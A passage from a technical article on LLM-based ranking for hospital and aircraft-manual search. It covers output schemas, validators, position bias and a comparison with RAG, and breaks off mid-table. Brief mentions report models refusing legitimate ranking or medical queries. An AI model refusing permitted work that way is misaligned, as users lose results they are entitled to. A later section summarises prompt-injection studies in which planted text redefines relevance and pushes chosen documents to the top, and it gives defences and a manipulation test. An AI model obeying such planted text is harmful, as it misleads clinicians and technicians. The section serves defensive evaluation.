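Each extra candidate doubles the size of the grammar. A mask avoids this growth by storing one yes-or-no entry per candidate and crossing one off at each step, so not every case has to be written out in advance.

To use a mask, the developer needs control over how the software picks tokens, which usually means running an open-weight model. The mask must block the closing bracket until the list is long enough. If the model writes 12 as two tokens, "1" and "2", the mask can't simply block "1" after the model has used candidate 1, because that would also block 10 to 19. Xu and colleagues avoid this by adding a new token to the vocabulary for each index, and Liu and colleagues use letters.

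Diffusion language models, which fill in several positions at once, need an extra rule because two positions can be assigned the same index in the same step. Liu and colleagues list every pairing of a position with an unused index, accept the most probable first, and skip any later pairing whose position or index is already taken.

With a commercial service, a developer could imitate a mask by making one call for each position in the ranking and listing only the remaining indices in each schema. But the service has to compile every new schema, so it is usually simpler to let the validator catch repeated indices.

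### Which rules the services enforce

OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* and Anthropic's *Structured outputs* list the schema rules that each company supports. dottxt, a company that makes software for constrained decoding, publishes a comparison that also covers Google's Gemini, and AWS documents Amazon's Bedrock service. In the second half of 2026 the position was:

| Service | Numbers within a range | Fixed list length | No repeats |
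|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Only by listing each allowed number | No | No |
| Amazon Bedrock | Only by listing each allowed number | No | No |

Anthropic and Amazon can require a list to have at least one item, but not at least five. Databricks' *Structured outputs* warns that its service does not enforce limits on list length. OpenAI drops range and length rules for fine-tuned models, so a hospital that trains its own version of a model may lose checks that worked before.

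A developer can work around a missing length rule by asking for named places instead of a list. This schema requires exactly three choices from five candidates:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "first":  {"type": "integer", "enum": [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]},
    "second": {"type": "integer", "enum": [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]},
    "third":  {"type": "integer", "enum": [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]}
  },
  "required": ["first", "second", "third"],
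  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

It fixes the range and the length, but "second" can still equal "first".

Numbers also work better in a schema than titles. Anthropic warns that its models may change the capitalization of text values. It also warns that schemas must not contain patients' health information, because it stores schemas separately with weaker protection. A schema that contains only the numbers 1 to 50 avoids both problems. It stays the same for every query, so the service can reuse the compiled grammar.

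Client libraries can remove rules from a schema before sending it to the service. Anthropic's Python and TypeScript libraries remove unsupported rules, such as minimum and maximum. A developer's blog post, *AI SDK Google silently strips minItems maxItems*, reports that a library for calling Google's models also deleted length and range rules, without warning. This is a single report about one version of the library, but developers can check for the problem by logging the request that leaves their server.

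Both OpenAI and Anthropic say that an output may not match even a supported schema if the model refuses the request for safety reasons or reaches its token limit. A query about an overdose or a weapon system could plausibly trigger a refusal in legitimate work. OpenAI's older JSON mode guarantees only valid JSON, not a particular schema. OpenAI introduced Structured Outputs to add that guarantee (*Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, 2024).

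### How often outputs are malformed

Pradeep and colleagues counted malformed outputs by type in 2023. They compared GPT-4 with RankZephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters that they had trained to rank. Each model reordered 100 passages per query, one window at a time, with only a prompt to enforce the format:

| Model | Passages per window | Valid | Wrong format | Repeated index | Missing index |
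|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20 | 95.11% | 4.66% | 0.19% | 0.04% |
| RankZephyr, trained on windows of various sizes | 20 | 99.78% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.00% |
| RankZephyr, trained only on windows of 20 | 20 | 98.86% | 0.23% | 0.80% | 0.11% |
| RankZephyr, trained only on windows of 20 | 10 | 38.74% | 0.98% | 12.05% | 48.24% |

Most of GPT-4's malformed outputs were refusals to rank. Each query took nine calls, so with a failure rate of 5% per call, 36% of queries would have had at least one failure if failures were independent. The last row shows that a specially trained ranker can fail badly on a list length it did not see in training, even a shorter one.

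General models also lose items when they only have to sort a list, not judge relevance. *SortBench* (Herbold, 2025) tested seven models, all now old, on lists of up to 256 numbers or words. All seven dropped items or added new ones when the lists were long.

In *PRISMR*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a more severe failure they call parse collapse, in which a model writes fluent output but silently leaves out most of the candidates. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that reads text and images, lists of product reviews and asked it to score each one. With 20 reviews, code could find scores for 14.4% of them when they had no images and 12.1% when each had two. In the main test, with one image per review, the share fell from 11.3% with 10 reviews to 2.0% with 50 and 1.0% with 100.

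The share falls steeply with length, apparently because the model wrote one score and stopped, however long the list was. 11.3% of 10, 2.0% of 50 and 1.0% of 100 are each about one score. A misunderstood instruction would explain this better than a loss of attention over a long list. When the researchers asked the same model for an order of indices instead of scores, the share was between 90% and 94% at every length from 10 to 100.

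Their training data give clearer evidence that list length matters. GPT-5.4 scored the reviews, and the researchers discarded any output with a missing line, a repeated or out-of-range index, or the wrong format. They discarded 5.9% of outputs for lists of 10 and 20.6% for lists of 50, which are high rates for a model that was among the best available at the time.

*VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification*, in which a model ranks photographs, shows where the rise begins. These are the results for the scenario with the most failures:

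| Candidates | Valid after a correction request | Still invalid |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 8.9% | 1.6% |
| 30 | 20.9% | 1.7% |
| 40 | 32.0% | 2.6% |

Failures increased with length in the other scenarios too, though less steeply. The model also mattered. With six candidates, *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification* reports successful corrections for 0.23% of queries with Qwen3.6-27B and 6.79% with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has more parameters in total but uses only some of them for each token. Lists of text may behave differently from lists of photographs, but failures are likely to be common when only a prompt is used to request a permutation of 50 candidates. Asking for an ordered top five is an easy way to reduce them.

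None of these experiments gives a separate rate for out-of-range indices. Jiang and colleagues treat them as their own category but say only that omissions were the main problem.

### The validator

The validator for a rank-only design should check everything that the schema might have missed. Here n is the number of candidates and k is the number of indices the model should return:

```
def check(reply, n, k):
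    if not reply.finished:                   return "refused or cut off"
    data = parse_json(reply.text)            # None if there is any other text
    if not is_list_of_integers(data):        return "wrong format"
    if data == [0]:                          return "no match"
    if any(i < 1 or i > n for i in data):    return "out of range"
    if len(set(data)) < len(data):           return "repeated index"
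    if len(data) != k:                       return "wrong length"
    return "valid"
```

The third check accepts 0 on its own as an abstention. The function returns a reason for each rejection so that the software can log it and include it in a correction request.

Suppose the right answer is `[3, 1, 5, 2, 4]` and the model returns one of the three outputs below. The last column shows the result when software tries to repair the output instead of rejecting it. The software collects the numbers in order, drops any that are repeated or out of range, and adds missing ones at the end.

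| Output | Verdict | Order after repair |
|---|---|---|
| `Here are the 5 tasks: [3, 1, 5, 2, 4]` | Wrong format | 5, 3, 1, 2, 4 |
| `[3, 1, 3, 2, 4]` | Repeated index | 3, 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| `[2, 0, 4, 1, 3]` | Out of range | 2, 4, 1, 3, 5 |

In the first case, the repair takes the 5 from the introductory sentence and puts the wrong task on top, although the model had ranked the tasks correctly. In the third case, the model has counted from 0 instead of 1, so every number is wrong. The 0 is the only visible sign of this, and the repair discards it. The first task the technician would see is the one for changing the alarm's loudness.

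### Repair, retry and fallback

Jiang and colleagues used a similar repair for one of the methods they compared, to give it credit for any ranking that code could recover. That is generous in a benchmark, but in a hospital it is safer to repair only errors that leave no doubt about the model's choice, such as spaces around the list. If a list is too short, software can keep its order and add the missing candidates in the retriever's order, so that the user still gets all of them, but it should record the output as malformed.

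A retry takes another call but often works. *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification* allows two retries, each continuing the conversation with a message that gives the reason for the rejection and repeats the required format. In the scenario above with 40 candidates, the first output was invalid for 34.6% of queries, and retrying fixed more than 90% of those. Resending the same prompt may not help, because some models always give the same output for the same input, as Pradeep and colleagues note of RankZephyr. The retry should therefore change something, for example by adding the reason for the rejection or shortening the list. Retrying is also unlikely to help after a refusal.

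If the retries fail, the fallback shows the retriever's order. This is safe in the sense that all the text is approved, but it can hide a failing ranker. Jo's aircraft benchmark, where Hit@5 was 91.64% with the ranker and 85.34% without it, shows how. If the ranker failed on a fifth of typical queries and the software quietly fell back each time, Hit@5 would be:

0.8 × 91.64% + 0.2 × 85.34% = 90.38%

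Few people would notice a drop of 1.26 points. Even if the ranker stopped working, users would still find the right task among the first five titles 85% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues' results show the same effect. They gave a neutral 5 out of 10 to every review without a readable score. On lists of 10 reviews, the model that had scored only about one review per list still achieved an nDCG of 0.767, close to the 0.799 it achieved when asked to order the reviews. Jiang and colleagues estimate that a random order would score about 0.77.

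The screen should therefore say when it is showing an unranked list, and the software should monitor:

- the share of first outputs that the validator rejects, by reason and by list length
- the share of retries that succeed
- the share of queries that end in the fallback
- Hit@k on test queries, calculated separately for ranked lists and fallback lists
- the share of valid outputs that repeat the order of the prompt

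The last item catches a ranker that produces valid lists but doesn't order them by relevance. When Jiang and colleagues applied a model trained on product reviews to nature photographs, every output was valid, but its nDCG was no better than chance. The scores seemed to depend on each photograph's position in the list rather than on what it showed.

Developers should compare these rates before and after every change of model, prompt or software library. RankLLM, the package by Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, saves each prompt and response with the results and can pick out malformed responses. This makes it easier to find out why a rate has changed.

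### Do strict formats lower accuracy?

In 2024, Tam and colleagues argued in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models reason less well when they have to answer in a strict format such as JSON, and that stricter formats generally do more harm. On classification tasks, which are closer to ranking, strict formats sometimes helped. Part of the problem was that some outputs gave the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not affect it. *Say What You Mean*, a reply from a company that sells constrained decoding, objected that the comparison had used different prompts for free and structured answers. With better-matched prompts, it found that structured answers were at least as accurate. The company had an interest in that result, but its objection to the prompts was reasonable.

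Results from 2026 suggest that the effect depends on the model. In *The Constraint Tax* and *The Structured Output Benchmark*, only small models lost much accuracy.

The experiments by Jiang and colleagues are closer to ranking, and there the strict format did better. They compared a method that had to write a score for every review with one that wrote an order freely. Both used Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Reviews | nDCG, order written freely | nDCG, a score required for each review |
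|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.799 | 0.910 |
| 20 | 0.668 | 0.858 |
| 50 | 0.597 | 0.789 |
| 100 | 0.538 | 0.757 |

The results can't show that enforcement itself improves ranking, because the model gives scores in one method and an order in the other, and each figure comes from only 30 products. But they give no sign that enforcement does harm. Quality still fell as the lists grew, even though every output of the strict method was valid. Jiang and colleagues conclude that enforcing the format does not solve the problem of long lists.

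When a capable model returns only a few numbers, enforcing the format probably does little harm. A bigger risk is that the format leaves the model no room to reason before it answers. Each token a model writes gives it another round of computation before the next one, and a model that must begin with `[3` chooses the first index without any of these extra rounds. A fair test on the developer's own queries would allow the same amount of reasoning with and without enforcement.

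### Reasoning that users never see

A rank-only design can let the model reason at length, as long as only the final indices reach the lookup. Many current models write their reasoning in a separate part of the response. Anthropic says its grammars do not constrain this part, so the model can reason freely and still return a list that fits the schema. Software passes only the final list to the validator and discards or logs the rest.

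For models without a separate reasoning part, the developer can make two calls. The first asks for an analysis of the candidates, and the second receives that analysis and returns only indices. A cheaper option is a single call with a schema that puts a short explanation field before the indices. OpenAI's API produces fields in schema order. Anthropic's puts required fields before optional ones, so if the explanation is optional and the indices are required, the model will choose before it explains. Anthropic also warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may lead to a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

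The server should remove the explanation before it sends the response to the user's device. If the browser receives the full response and the page only hides the explanation, a later change to the page could reveal it. The logs also need protection, because the explanation may repeat patient details from the query.

Reasoning takes time and tokens, and it does not always help. When *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification* dropped the instruction to reason step by step, the right person came first 0.16 percentage points less often, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Herbold's sorting test, the best and the worst of the seven models were both reasoning models. The best, o3-mini, sometimes converted words such as "three" into numerals, so it did not return exactly the items it had received. A long analysis can also reach the token limit before the model has written any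 indices, so the limit should leave room for the list.

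## Testing for wrong order and manipulated rankings

A list of indices can pass every validator check and still be in the wrong order. A candidate's position in the prompt can affect its rank, and so can text planted in a document to influence the model. Developers can test for both, but they first need a way to score a ranking.

### Scoring an order with nDCG

Unlike Hit@k, nDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain) depends on how high each relevant item is. For the first k results:

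DCG@k = r₁/log₂ 2 + r₂/log₂ 3 + … + rₖ/log₂(k + 1)

nDCG@k = DCG@k ÷ DCG@k of the best possible order

Here rᵢ is 1 if result i is relevant and 0 if it is not. Some test collections use higher numbers for highly relevant results. If only one result is relevant, nDCG@10 is 1 when that result comes first, 0.63 when second, 0.50 when third, 0.29 when tenth and 0 when below tenth. If two results are relevant and the ranker puts them first and fourth, DCG is 1 + 0.43 = 1.43. The best possible DCG is 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so nDCG is 0.88.

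An average nDCG is hard to translate into risk because ranking a dangerous task above the right one lowers the score by as much as ranking a harmless task above it.

### Position bias

Position bias is a model's tendency to rank the same candidates differently when they appear in a different order in the prompt. Most LLMs process text from left to right, so what the model computes for candidate 1 cannot take candidate 5 into account. Training can make the bias worse. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the relevant passages in a common training set for rankers were mostly near the top of the input. A model trained on this set can learn to favour that part of the list.

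Retrievers also put their best results at the top, so a ranker that favours early candidates can seem more accurate than it is. Qiao and colleagues trained several versions of a ranker with 7 billion parameters and tested each with the candidates in the retriever's order and in random order. These are averages over ten datasets:

| Training examples | nDCG@10, retriever's order | nDCG@10, random order |
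|---|---|---|
| Not shuffled | 0.502 | 0.403 |
| Randomly shuffled | 0.516 | 0.498 |
| Each passage in many positions, plus a correction for position | 0.524 | 0.520 |

The version trained without shuffling lost a fifth of its score when it could no longer rely on the retriever's order.

Rankers differ in which positions they favour. In the experiments by Qiao and colleagues, passages near the end of the input were less likely to rise to the top. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) reports the opposite for Llama 3.2 3B recommending films, where late candidates reached the top five more often. In *Ranked by Position*, Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026) gave the same model extra training on the same film data and scored the candidates differently. Their version favoured candidates a little before the middle. No single order is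 therefore safe for every ranker, and developers should test again whenever they change the model, training or scoring method.

An item's position in the prompt can have a large effect on its rank. When Zhang and colleagues moved an irrelevant film through all 25 positions in the prompt, its average rank varied by 3.1 places. They tried five ways of telling the model to ignore the order, but the variation stayed between 2.9 and 3.2 places.

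### A shuffle test

The test needs a set of queries with known answers. For each query, the developer should:

1. Run the ranker several times on the retriever's order, to see how much the output varies by chance.
2. Shuffle the candidates, number them again and run the ranker on the new list. Repeat this with several shuffles.
3. Convert every index back into a permanent document number, because index 3 stands for a different document in each shuffle.
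4. Compare the top five results.

Suppose that the hospital's retriever had returned ten pump tasks, A to J, and that C is the right one. The test might give:

| Order of candidates in the prompt | Top five | Position of C |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever's order | C, A, E, B, D | 1 |
| Shuffle 1 | C, E, A, D, G | 1 |
| Shuffle 2 | A, C, F, E, B | 2 |
| Shuffle 3 | C, A, E, D, B | 1 |

The overlap between two runs is the number of tasks that their top fives share, divided by five. Shuffles 1 and 2 share A, C and E, so their overlap is 60%. The average overlap across all six pairs of runs is 80%. The right task is in the top five in every run and ranks first in all but one.

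Researchers often compare whole rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of item pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Bito and colleagues gave three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters lists of 25 candidates, each in 20 different orders. They read the rankings from token probabilities, so random sampling did not affect the results. The average τ was between 0.58 and 0.70. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 0.64 on films, which means that two of its rankings of the same 25 films disagreed, on average, on the order of about 55 of the 300 pairs.

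These models are small, and none of the work on position bias described here tested the best models of late 2026. But larger models may not be less sensitive to order. Zhang and colleagues measured how easily reordering could promote irrelevant items and found no consistent improvement as models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

Stability is also no proof of quality. A program that sorted the titles alphabetically would pass every shuffle test.

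### Permutation self-consistency

Developers can reduce position bias by ranking several shuffled lists and combining the results. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, call this permutation self-consistency. It works as follows:

1. Shuffle the candidates several times and have the model rank each list.
2. For each pair of candidates, count how many rankings put each one higher.
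3. Choose the final order that contradicts as few of these votes as possible.

In the four runs above, C beats A three times, A beats E three times, and C beats E every time. The order C, A, E contradicts only two of these twelve votes, while every other order contradicts at least four.

Finding the exact best order is slow for long lists, but good approximations exist. In tests by Tang and colleagues, reciprocal rank fusion, the formula for combining keyword and embedding searches, achieved on average 93.5% of the benefit of finding the exact order. It also suits a ranker that returns only a top five, because an item missing from one list gets no points from that list.

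Combining rankings helps because the errors caused by position change with each shuffle, while the relevance of the documents stays the same. Tang and colleagues prove that the combined order approaches the true one as the number of rankings grows, if each ranking gets part of the order right and its errors are random. The proof does not cover mistakes that the model makes every time, and combining rankings will not correct them.

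The 2023 gains were useful but varied by model. With 20 passages from a BM25 search and 20 shuffles, GPT-4's nDCG@10 rose from 0.609 to 0.649 on the 2019 TREC queries and from 0.578 to 0.625 on the 2020 queries. GPT-3.5's score rose by only 0.005 and 0.020. RankVicuna, whose training already included shuffled lists, gained 0.4% on average.

Twenty shuffles take 20 model calls per query instead of one. Five shuffles gave about two-thirds of the benefit, and the calls can run at the same time, so the user doesn't have to wait much longer. With five shuffles, a hospital with 1,000 queries a day would make 5,000 calls a day.

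### Other corrections

Bito and colleagues compared three ways to correct position bias. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B on lists of 25 films:

| Method | Calls per query | Relevant film in top five | Average τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking | 1 | 55.6% | 0.64 |
| Combine three shuffled rankings | 3 | 54.8% | 0.75 |
| Pick the best film, remove it, reshuffle the rest and repeat | 25 | 56.3% | 0.83 |
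| STELLA, which estimates the effect of each position and corrects for it | up to 10 | 59.2% | 0.12 |

STELLA had the best hit rate but by far the least consistent rankings, both with the other two models and for book recommendations as well. It gave items at every position in the prompt a similar chance of reaching the top five. A developer who checked only the hit rate and those averages would have missed the inconsistency. However, τ covers all 25 positions and STELLA uses only the model's first choice from each run, so its top five may be more consistent than its τ of 0.12 suggests. STELLA also needs a one-off calibration, which takes up to 18,750 calls for lists of 25 if each calibration list contains one relevant item.

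Picking one film at a time gave the most consistent order, but the calls must run one after another. 25 calls in a row may be too slow for a technician at a screen.

Developers who train their own ranker can avoid the extra calls. Zhang and colleagues changed how their model processes the list so that the order of candidates had almost no effect. This raised τ on films from 0.845 to 0.992, but lowered nDCG@10 from 0.829 to 0.784 on films and from 0.618 to 0.510 on books. Averaging the scores from 20 shuffles raised nDCG on films to 0.848, but took 20 times as much computation. The corrected ranker from Qiao and colleagues was better overall than the other rankers they tested, but did slightly worse than some of them when the right passage was already among the first three. Permutation self-consistency still improved it, but by less than it improved an uncorrected ranker.

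### When instability predicts error

*Can LLM Rerankers Predict Their Own Ranking Performance?* tested whether disagreement between rankings shows which queries have gone wrong. Four models ranked the same list 20 more times, with some randomness but without shuffling the list. Agreement between the rankings correlated modestly with nDCG@10 (0.34 to 0.39). Some models repeated the same mistake, so their rankings could agree and still be wrong. Agreement could also fall harmlessly when many passages were relevant and the model put different ones on top each time. Asking the models for their confidence worked worse, because they gave a figure above 0.8 for most queries.

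Du (2026), in *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?*, found little support for saving model calls by ranking two shuffled lists per query and adding more only when the two rankings disagree. The study tested two 7-billion-parameter models on recommendation lists. Disagreement between two orderings had a correlation of only −0.06 to 0.28 with disagreement among four new ones. The correlation rose to between 0.60 and 0.72 when the four included the original two, because the calculation then partly compared those two orderings with themselves. Disagreement also did not predict whether combining more rankings would improve the result, although Du measured improvement by the balance between popular and obscure items, not by accuracy.

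Stability is more informative for comparing whole systems. Across 24 combinations of model and product type, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.97 between average τ and the share of irrelevant items that reordering could push into the top five, or −0.78 after adjusting for differences between product types. A shuffle test can therefore help a developer choose a ranker, but agreement on a single query is a poor reason to trust the ranking for that query.

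### Near-identical titles

Near-identical titles, which are common in aircraft manuals, are probably the hardest case for a ranker. Suppose a model scores each candidate on its content and adds as much as 0.5 points for a favourable position. Position cannot change the result if the right task leads by 2 points on content, but it can if two titles differ by one word and the lead is only 0.2 points. A user is also less likely to notice the error in that case, because the wrong title looks almost right.

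No study described here tested such titles directly. The nearest evidence comes from experiments by Zhang and colleagues, in which position had about twice as much effect on books as on films. They suggest that position matters more when the content gives the model less information, but the books and films also differed in other ways.

Developers can build a test set from their own collection:

1. Have software list pairs of titles that differ by only a word or a number, such as "left" and "right" or "removal" and "installation".
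2. Ask a technician to keep the pairs whose procedures really differ and to note what distinguishes them.
3. Write queries for each task, some with the distinguishing word and some that describe the situation in everyday language.
4. Put both tasks into a normal list of candidates and run each query twice, swapping the two tasks the second time.
5. Record whether the right task ranks above its near-twin.

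Some test queries should leave out the detail that distinguishes the two tasks. The right response is then to show both tasks, so the developer should score these queries separately.

The swap shows why a ranker fails. With 100 queries, the results might be:

| Right task listed earlier | Right task listed later | Queries | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked above its twin | Ranked above its twin | 70 | The ranker can tell the titles apart |
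| Ranked above its twin | Ranked below its twin | 18 | It favours the earlier candidate |
| Ranked below its twin | Ranked above its twin | 4 | It favours the later candidate |
| Ranked below its twin | Ranked below its twin | 8 | It misunderstands the difference |

The ranker would score 88% on a test that always listed the right task earlier and 74% on one that always listed it later, but it is reliable for only 70 of the 100 queries. Permutation self-consistency may help with the 22 queries where the result depends on position. For the other eight, the ranker needs better information, such as an excerpt from each procedure.

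If errors remain, the software can store the confirmed pairs of tasks and show both side by side whenever the ranker selects either one, so that the technician sees the word that distinguishes them.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection can make the model rank the wrong approved item first or move the right one down, even though it cannot add text to the screen in a rank-only design. If the screen shows only five results, the user won't see the right item once it drops to sixth place.

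*The Ranking Blind Spot* (Qian, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of planted text. One replaces the ranking task with a different task, and the other keeps the task but changes what counts as relevant. Both worked on a range of models, and the stronger models were often easier to manipulate.

Yin, Wang and colleagues repeated these tests in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) and got broadly similar results. In one test, a model ranked four passages, one of which contained text that redefined relevance. Qwen3-1.7B put the altered passage first in 18% of its valid answers, Qwen3-8B in 38%, Qwen3-32B in 97%, and Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1-mini in over 99%. A plausible reason is that larger models are better at following instructions, including ones they should ignore. There were exceptions, such as Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in its family, which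 almost always followed text that replaced the task when it compared two passages.

Yin and colleagues then measured the damage to a full search. BM25 retrieved 100 passages for each 2019 TREC query, and the researchers planted text in every irrelevant one. They tried both kinds of text, at the start and at the end of the passages:

| Ranker | nDCG@10, no attack | nDCG@10, four attacks |
|---|---|---|
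| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.729 | 0.07 to 0.30 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.720 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.673 | 0.28 to 0.48 |
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 0.695 | 0.69 to 0.71 |
| Flan-T5-Large (0.8B) | 0.660 | 0.66 to 0.68 |

BM25 alone scored 0.506, so Llama and both Gemma models did worse under attack than using no LLM. Attack text usually did more harm at the end of a passage than at the start.

This is a worst case, because the attacker would have to know which passages were irrelevant to each query and be able to alter all of them, which Yin and colleagues consider unlikely. They also used setwise ranking in groups of four, the method that had proved most vulnerable. But the test with a single altered passage assumed a much weaker attacker, and the stronger models nearly always failed it. That test used only four candidates, so the attack's success rate could differ with 50. The models date from 2025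 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

### How exposed a collection is

In a closed, certified collection, prompt injection adds little to what an attacker could already do. Someone who can alter an approved aircraft manual can change a torque value directly instead of trying to influence a ranker.

Some risk remains in a closed collection because not all the text in the prompt comes from it. A technician may paste a fault report or a supplier's email into the search box, and that text could contain instructions. Text extraction can also pick up words that a reviewer never saw, such as white text on a white page.

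The risk is much greater when the collection includes text from outside. A legal search may include documents filed by the opposing side, and a hospital search may include leaflets from companies that sell competing products. Outside parties cannot edit anyone else's documents, but they could use prompt injection to push their own to the top. Many systems fall between these extremes, with certified manuals and informal staff notes in the same index. Even harmless notes can push a certified task off the screen if they rank above it.

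### Defences

The most important defence is control over who can write to the collection. A named person should approve each change and review both the original page and the extracted text that the model will receive. If outside text is necessary, the system can search and rank it separately and show it in its own part of the screen. Planted text in a leaflet then can't affect the order of the certified tasks, because the two are never in the same prompt.

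The server should also build the candidate list itself. Zhang and colleagues studied a service that lets the user's software choose the order of the candidates. An attacker who tried up to 50 orders could move 12% of irrelevant films and up to 57% of irrelevant books into the top five without changing a word. A single random order moved 2.3% of irrelevant films into the top five.

If the prompt includes only document titles, text planted in the body of a document cannot affect the ranking. However, rankers tend to choose better when they also see a description, and using only titles offers no protection if outsiders can write them. Yin and colleagues found that attacks worked best on the collection with the shortest texts, about 50 words on average, possibly because the planted text made up more of each one. They did not test titles, but a strict limit on title length would leave an attacker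 less room.

The software can compare the language model's ranking with the retriever's and record the query for review if a document makes a suspicious jump, such as from 45th place to first. Some of these jumps will be correct, so the developer should first measure how often they occur in normal use. The comparison won't reveal an attack that raises a document's rank in both stages. *Illusions of Relevance* (Tamber and Lin, 2025) showed that adding a query's words to an unrelated passage can make both retrievers and rerankers score it as relevant.

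Software can limit the damage further by reserving a place on the screen for the retriever's first result, which leaves the ranker one fewer place to fill. In Jo's aircraft benchmark, the retriever's first result was the right task for 60.65% of queries. Even if an attacker fully controlled the ranker, the right task would therefore stay on the screen for at least that share of queries, as long as the attack did not affect the retriever.

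Another option is to use a ranker that is less susceptible to attack. Flan-T5-XL scored only 0.034 below Llama 3.3 70B without an attack, and its score barely changed under attack. Flan-T5 has a separate component that processes the whole input in both directions before the model generates any output. Yin and colleagues think this design and the model's training explain the resistance, but they did not test the two separately. Flan-T5 could not produce valid ranked lists in their tests, so a system that uses it needs pairwise or setwise ranking. Their tests also show resistance only to the attacks they tried. Tamber and Lin found weaknesses in every type of model they examined, including models that only score passages.

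Qian and colleagues suggest giving trusted instructions a separate channel, training models on examples of attacks and detecting manipulative text automatically, but they did not test these defences. Detection is difficult. Tamber and Lin report that classifiers often missed planted content.

Developers can measure the risk of manipulation on a copy of the collection. For each test query, they plant text in one irrelevant candidate and compare the new ranking with the original. They should count how often the altered document enters the top five and how often the correct document leaves it. They should test planted text at the start and at the end of documents. They should also repeat the test whenever the model changes, because a more capable model may be easier to manipulate.

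## Comparison with retrieval-augmented generation and verbatim quotation

With a ranked list, the user has to open a document, read it and work out the answer. A RAG system does this for the user, but the model writes the answer, which can contain fabrications. With verbatim quotation, the model selects a passage and software displays it word for word.

### How RAG writes an answer

RAG uses the same kind of retriever as a rank-only design, but the model then writes an answer from the retrieved passages, usually with citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare RAG to an open-book exam. If a lawyer asks when a court decided an obscure case, the model can read the year in the case record instead of guessing from memory. But errors can still occur at several points in the process.

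The retriever may miss the passage that contains the answer. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had medical experts check the top 16 passages for each of 200 questions. Only 21.8% of the passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. A model can still write a fluent answer when no passage is relevant, and the user may not notice that the documents contributed nothing to it.

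The model may misread a passage. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen. The study it cited had used a 400 mg dose but not examined which dose was safe. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) reports that models systematically failed to update an old clinical recommendation when given the evidence from the new guideline.

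The model may add a claim that appears in none of the retrieved passages. When Magesh and colleagues queried Westlaw's research tool, its answer cited a nonexistent paragraph of the US bankruptcy rules as making certain deadlines "jurisdictional", meaning that a court cannot waive them.

Finally, a citation may not support its claim, an error Magesh and colleagues call misgrounding. Their example correctly states that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. They think such answers may be more dangerous than invented cases, because a reader has to open and understand the source to notice the error. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that even a legal source on the right subject must also have authority in the relevant court and at the relevant date.

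### One dose question in three designs

Suppose that a hospital's approved collection contains these sections on exacillin, an imaginary antibiotic:

```
[1] Exacillin: adults
    500 mg every 8 hours.
    If kidney function is below 50 mL/min, use section 2.

[2] Exacillin: adults with reduced kidney function
    30 to 50 mL/min: 500 mg every 12 hours.
    Below 30 mL/min: 250 mg every 12 hours.
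    Do not give to patients on dialysis.

[3] Exacillin: children
    Calculate the dose from body weight.
```

A doctor asks for the dose for an adult with a kidney function of 25 mL/min. If everything works, the doctor sees:

| Design | Display |
|---|---|
| RAG | Give 250 mg every 12 hours, because kidney function is below 30 mL/min [2]. Do not give exacillin if the patient is on dialysis [2]. |
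| Verbatim quotation | "Below 30 mL/min: 250 mg every 12 hours. Do not give to patients on dialysis." (Section 2) |
| Rank-only | 1. Exacillin: adults with reduced kidney function<br>2. Exacillin: adults<br>3. Exacillin: children |

The RAG answer is the most convenient. It applies the rule to this patient and gives the reason. With the ranked list, the doctor has to open section 2 and find the right line. The same faults have different effects in each design:

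| Fault | RAG | Verbatim quotation | Rank-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retriever misses section 2 | Gives the normal adult dose, or a dose from memory | Quotes the normal adult dose | Lists only the other two sections |
| The model confuses the two kidney ranges | States 500 mg every 12 hours | Quotes the wrong line exactly | No effect on the text, but the doctor can make the same mistake |
| The model adds advice of its own | Says "Repeat the kidney test after two days [2]" | Impossible | Impossible |
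| The model leaves out the dialysis warning | The warning is missing | The warning is missing | Section 2 still contains the warning |
| The model prefers section 1 | States 500 mg every 8 hours | Quotes 500 mg every 8 hours | Puts the normal adult dose first |

In the last case, a hurried doctor could give three times the right daily amount with any of the three designs. Displaying complete sections has an advantage here, because section 1 includes an instruction to use section 2 for this patient, and only someone who sees the whole section will find it.

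### Error rates in legal research

Before 2024, providers of legal research tools advertised RAG as a solution to invented cases. LexisNexis, for example, promised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh and colleagues tested such claims in spring 2024 with 202 questions, which they registered publicly before the test. Some questions contained a false assumption, and many depended on the place or date. The researchers checked each answer by hand and counted it as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it:

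| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
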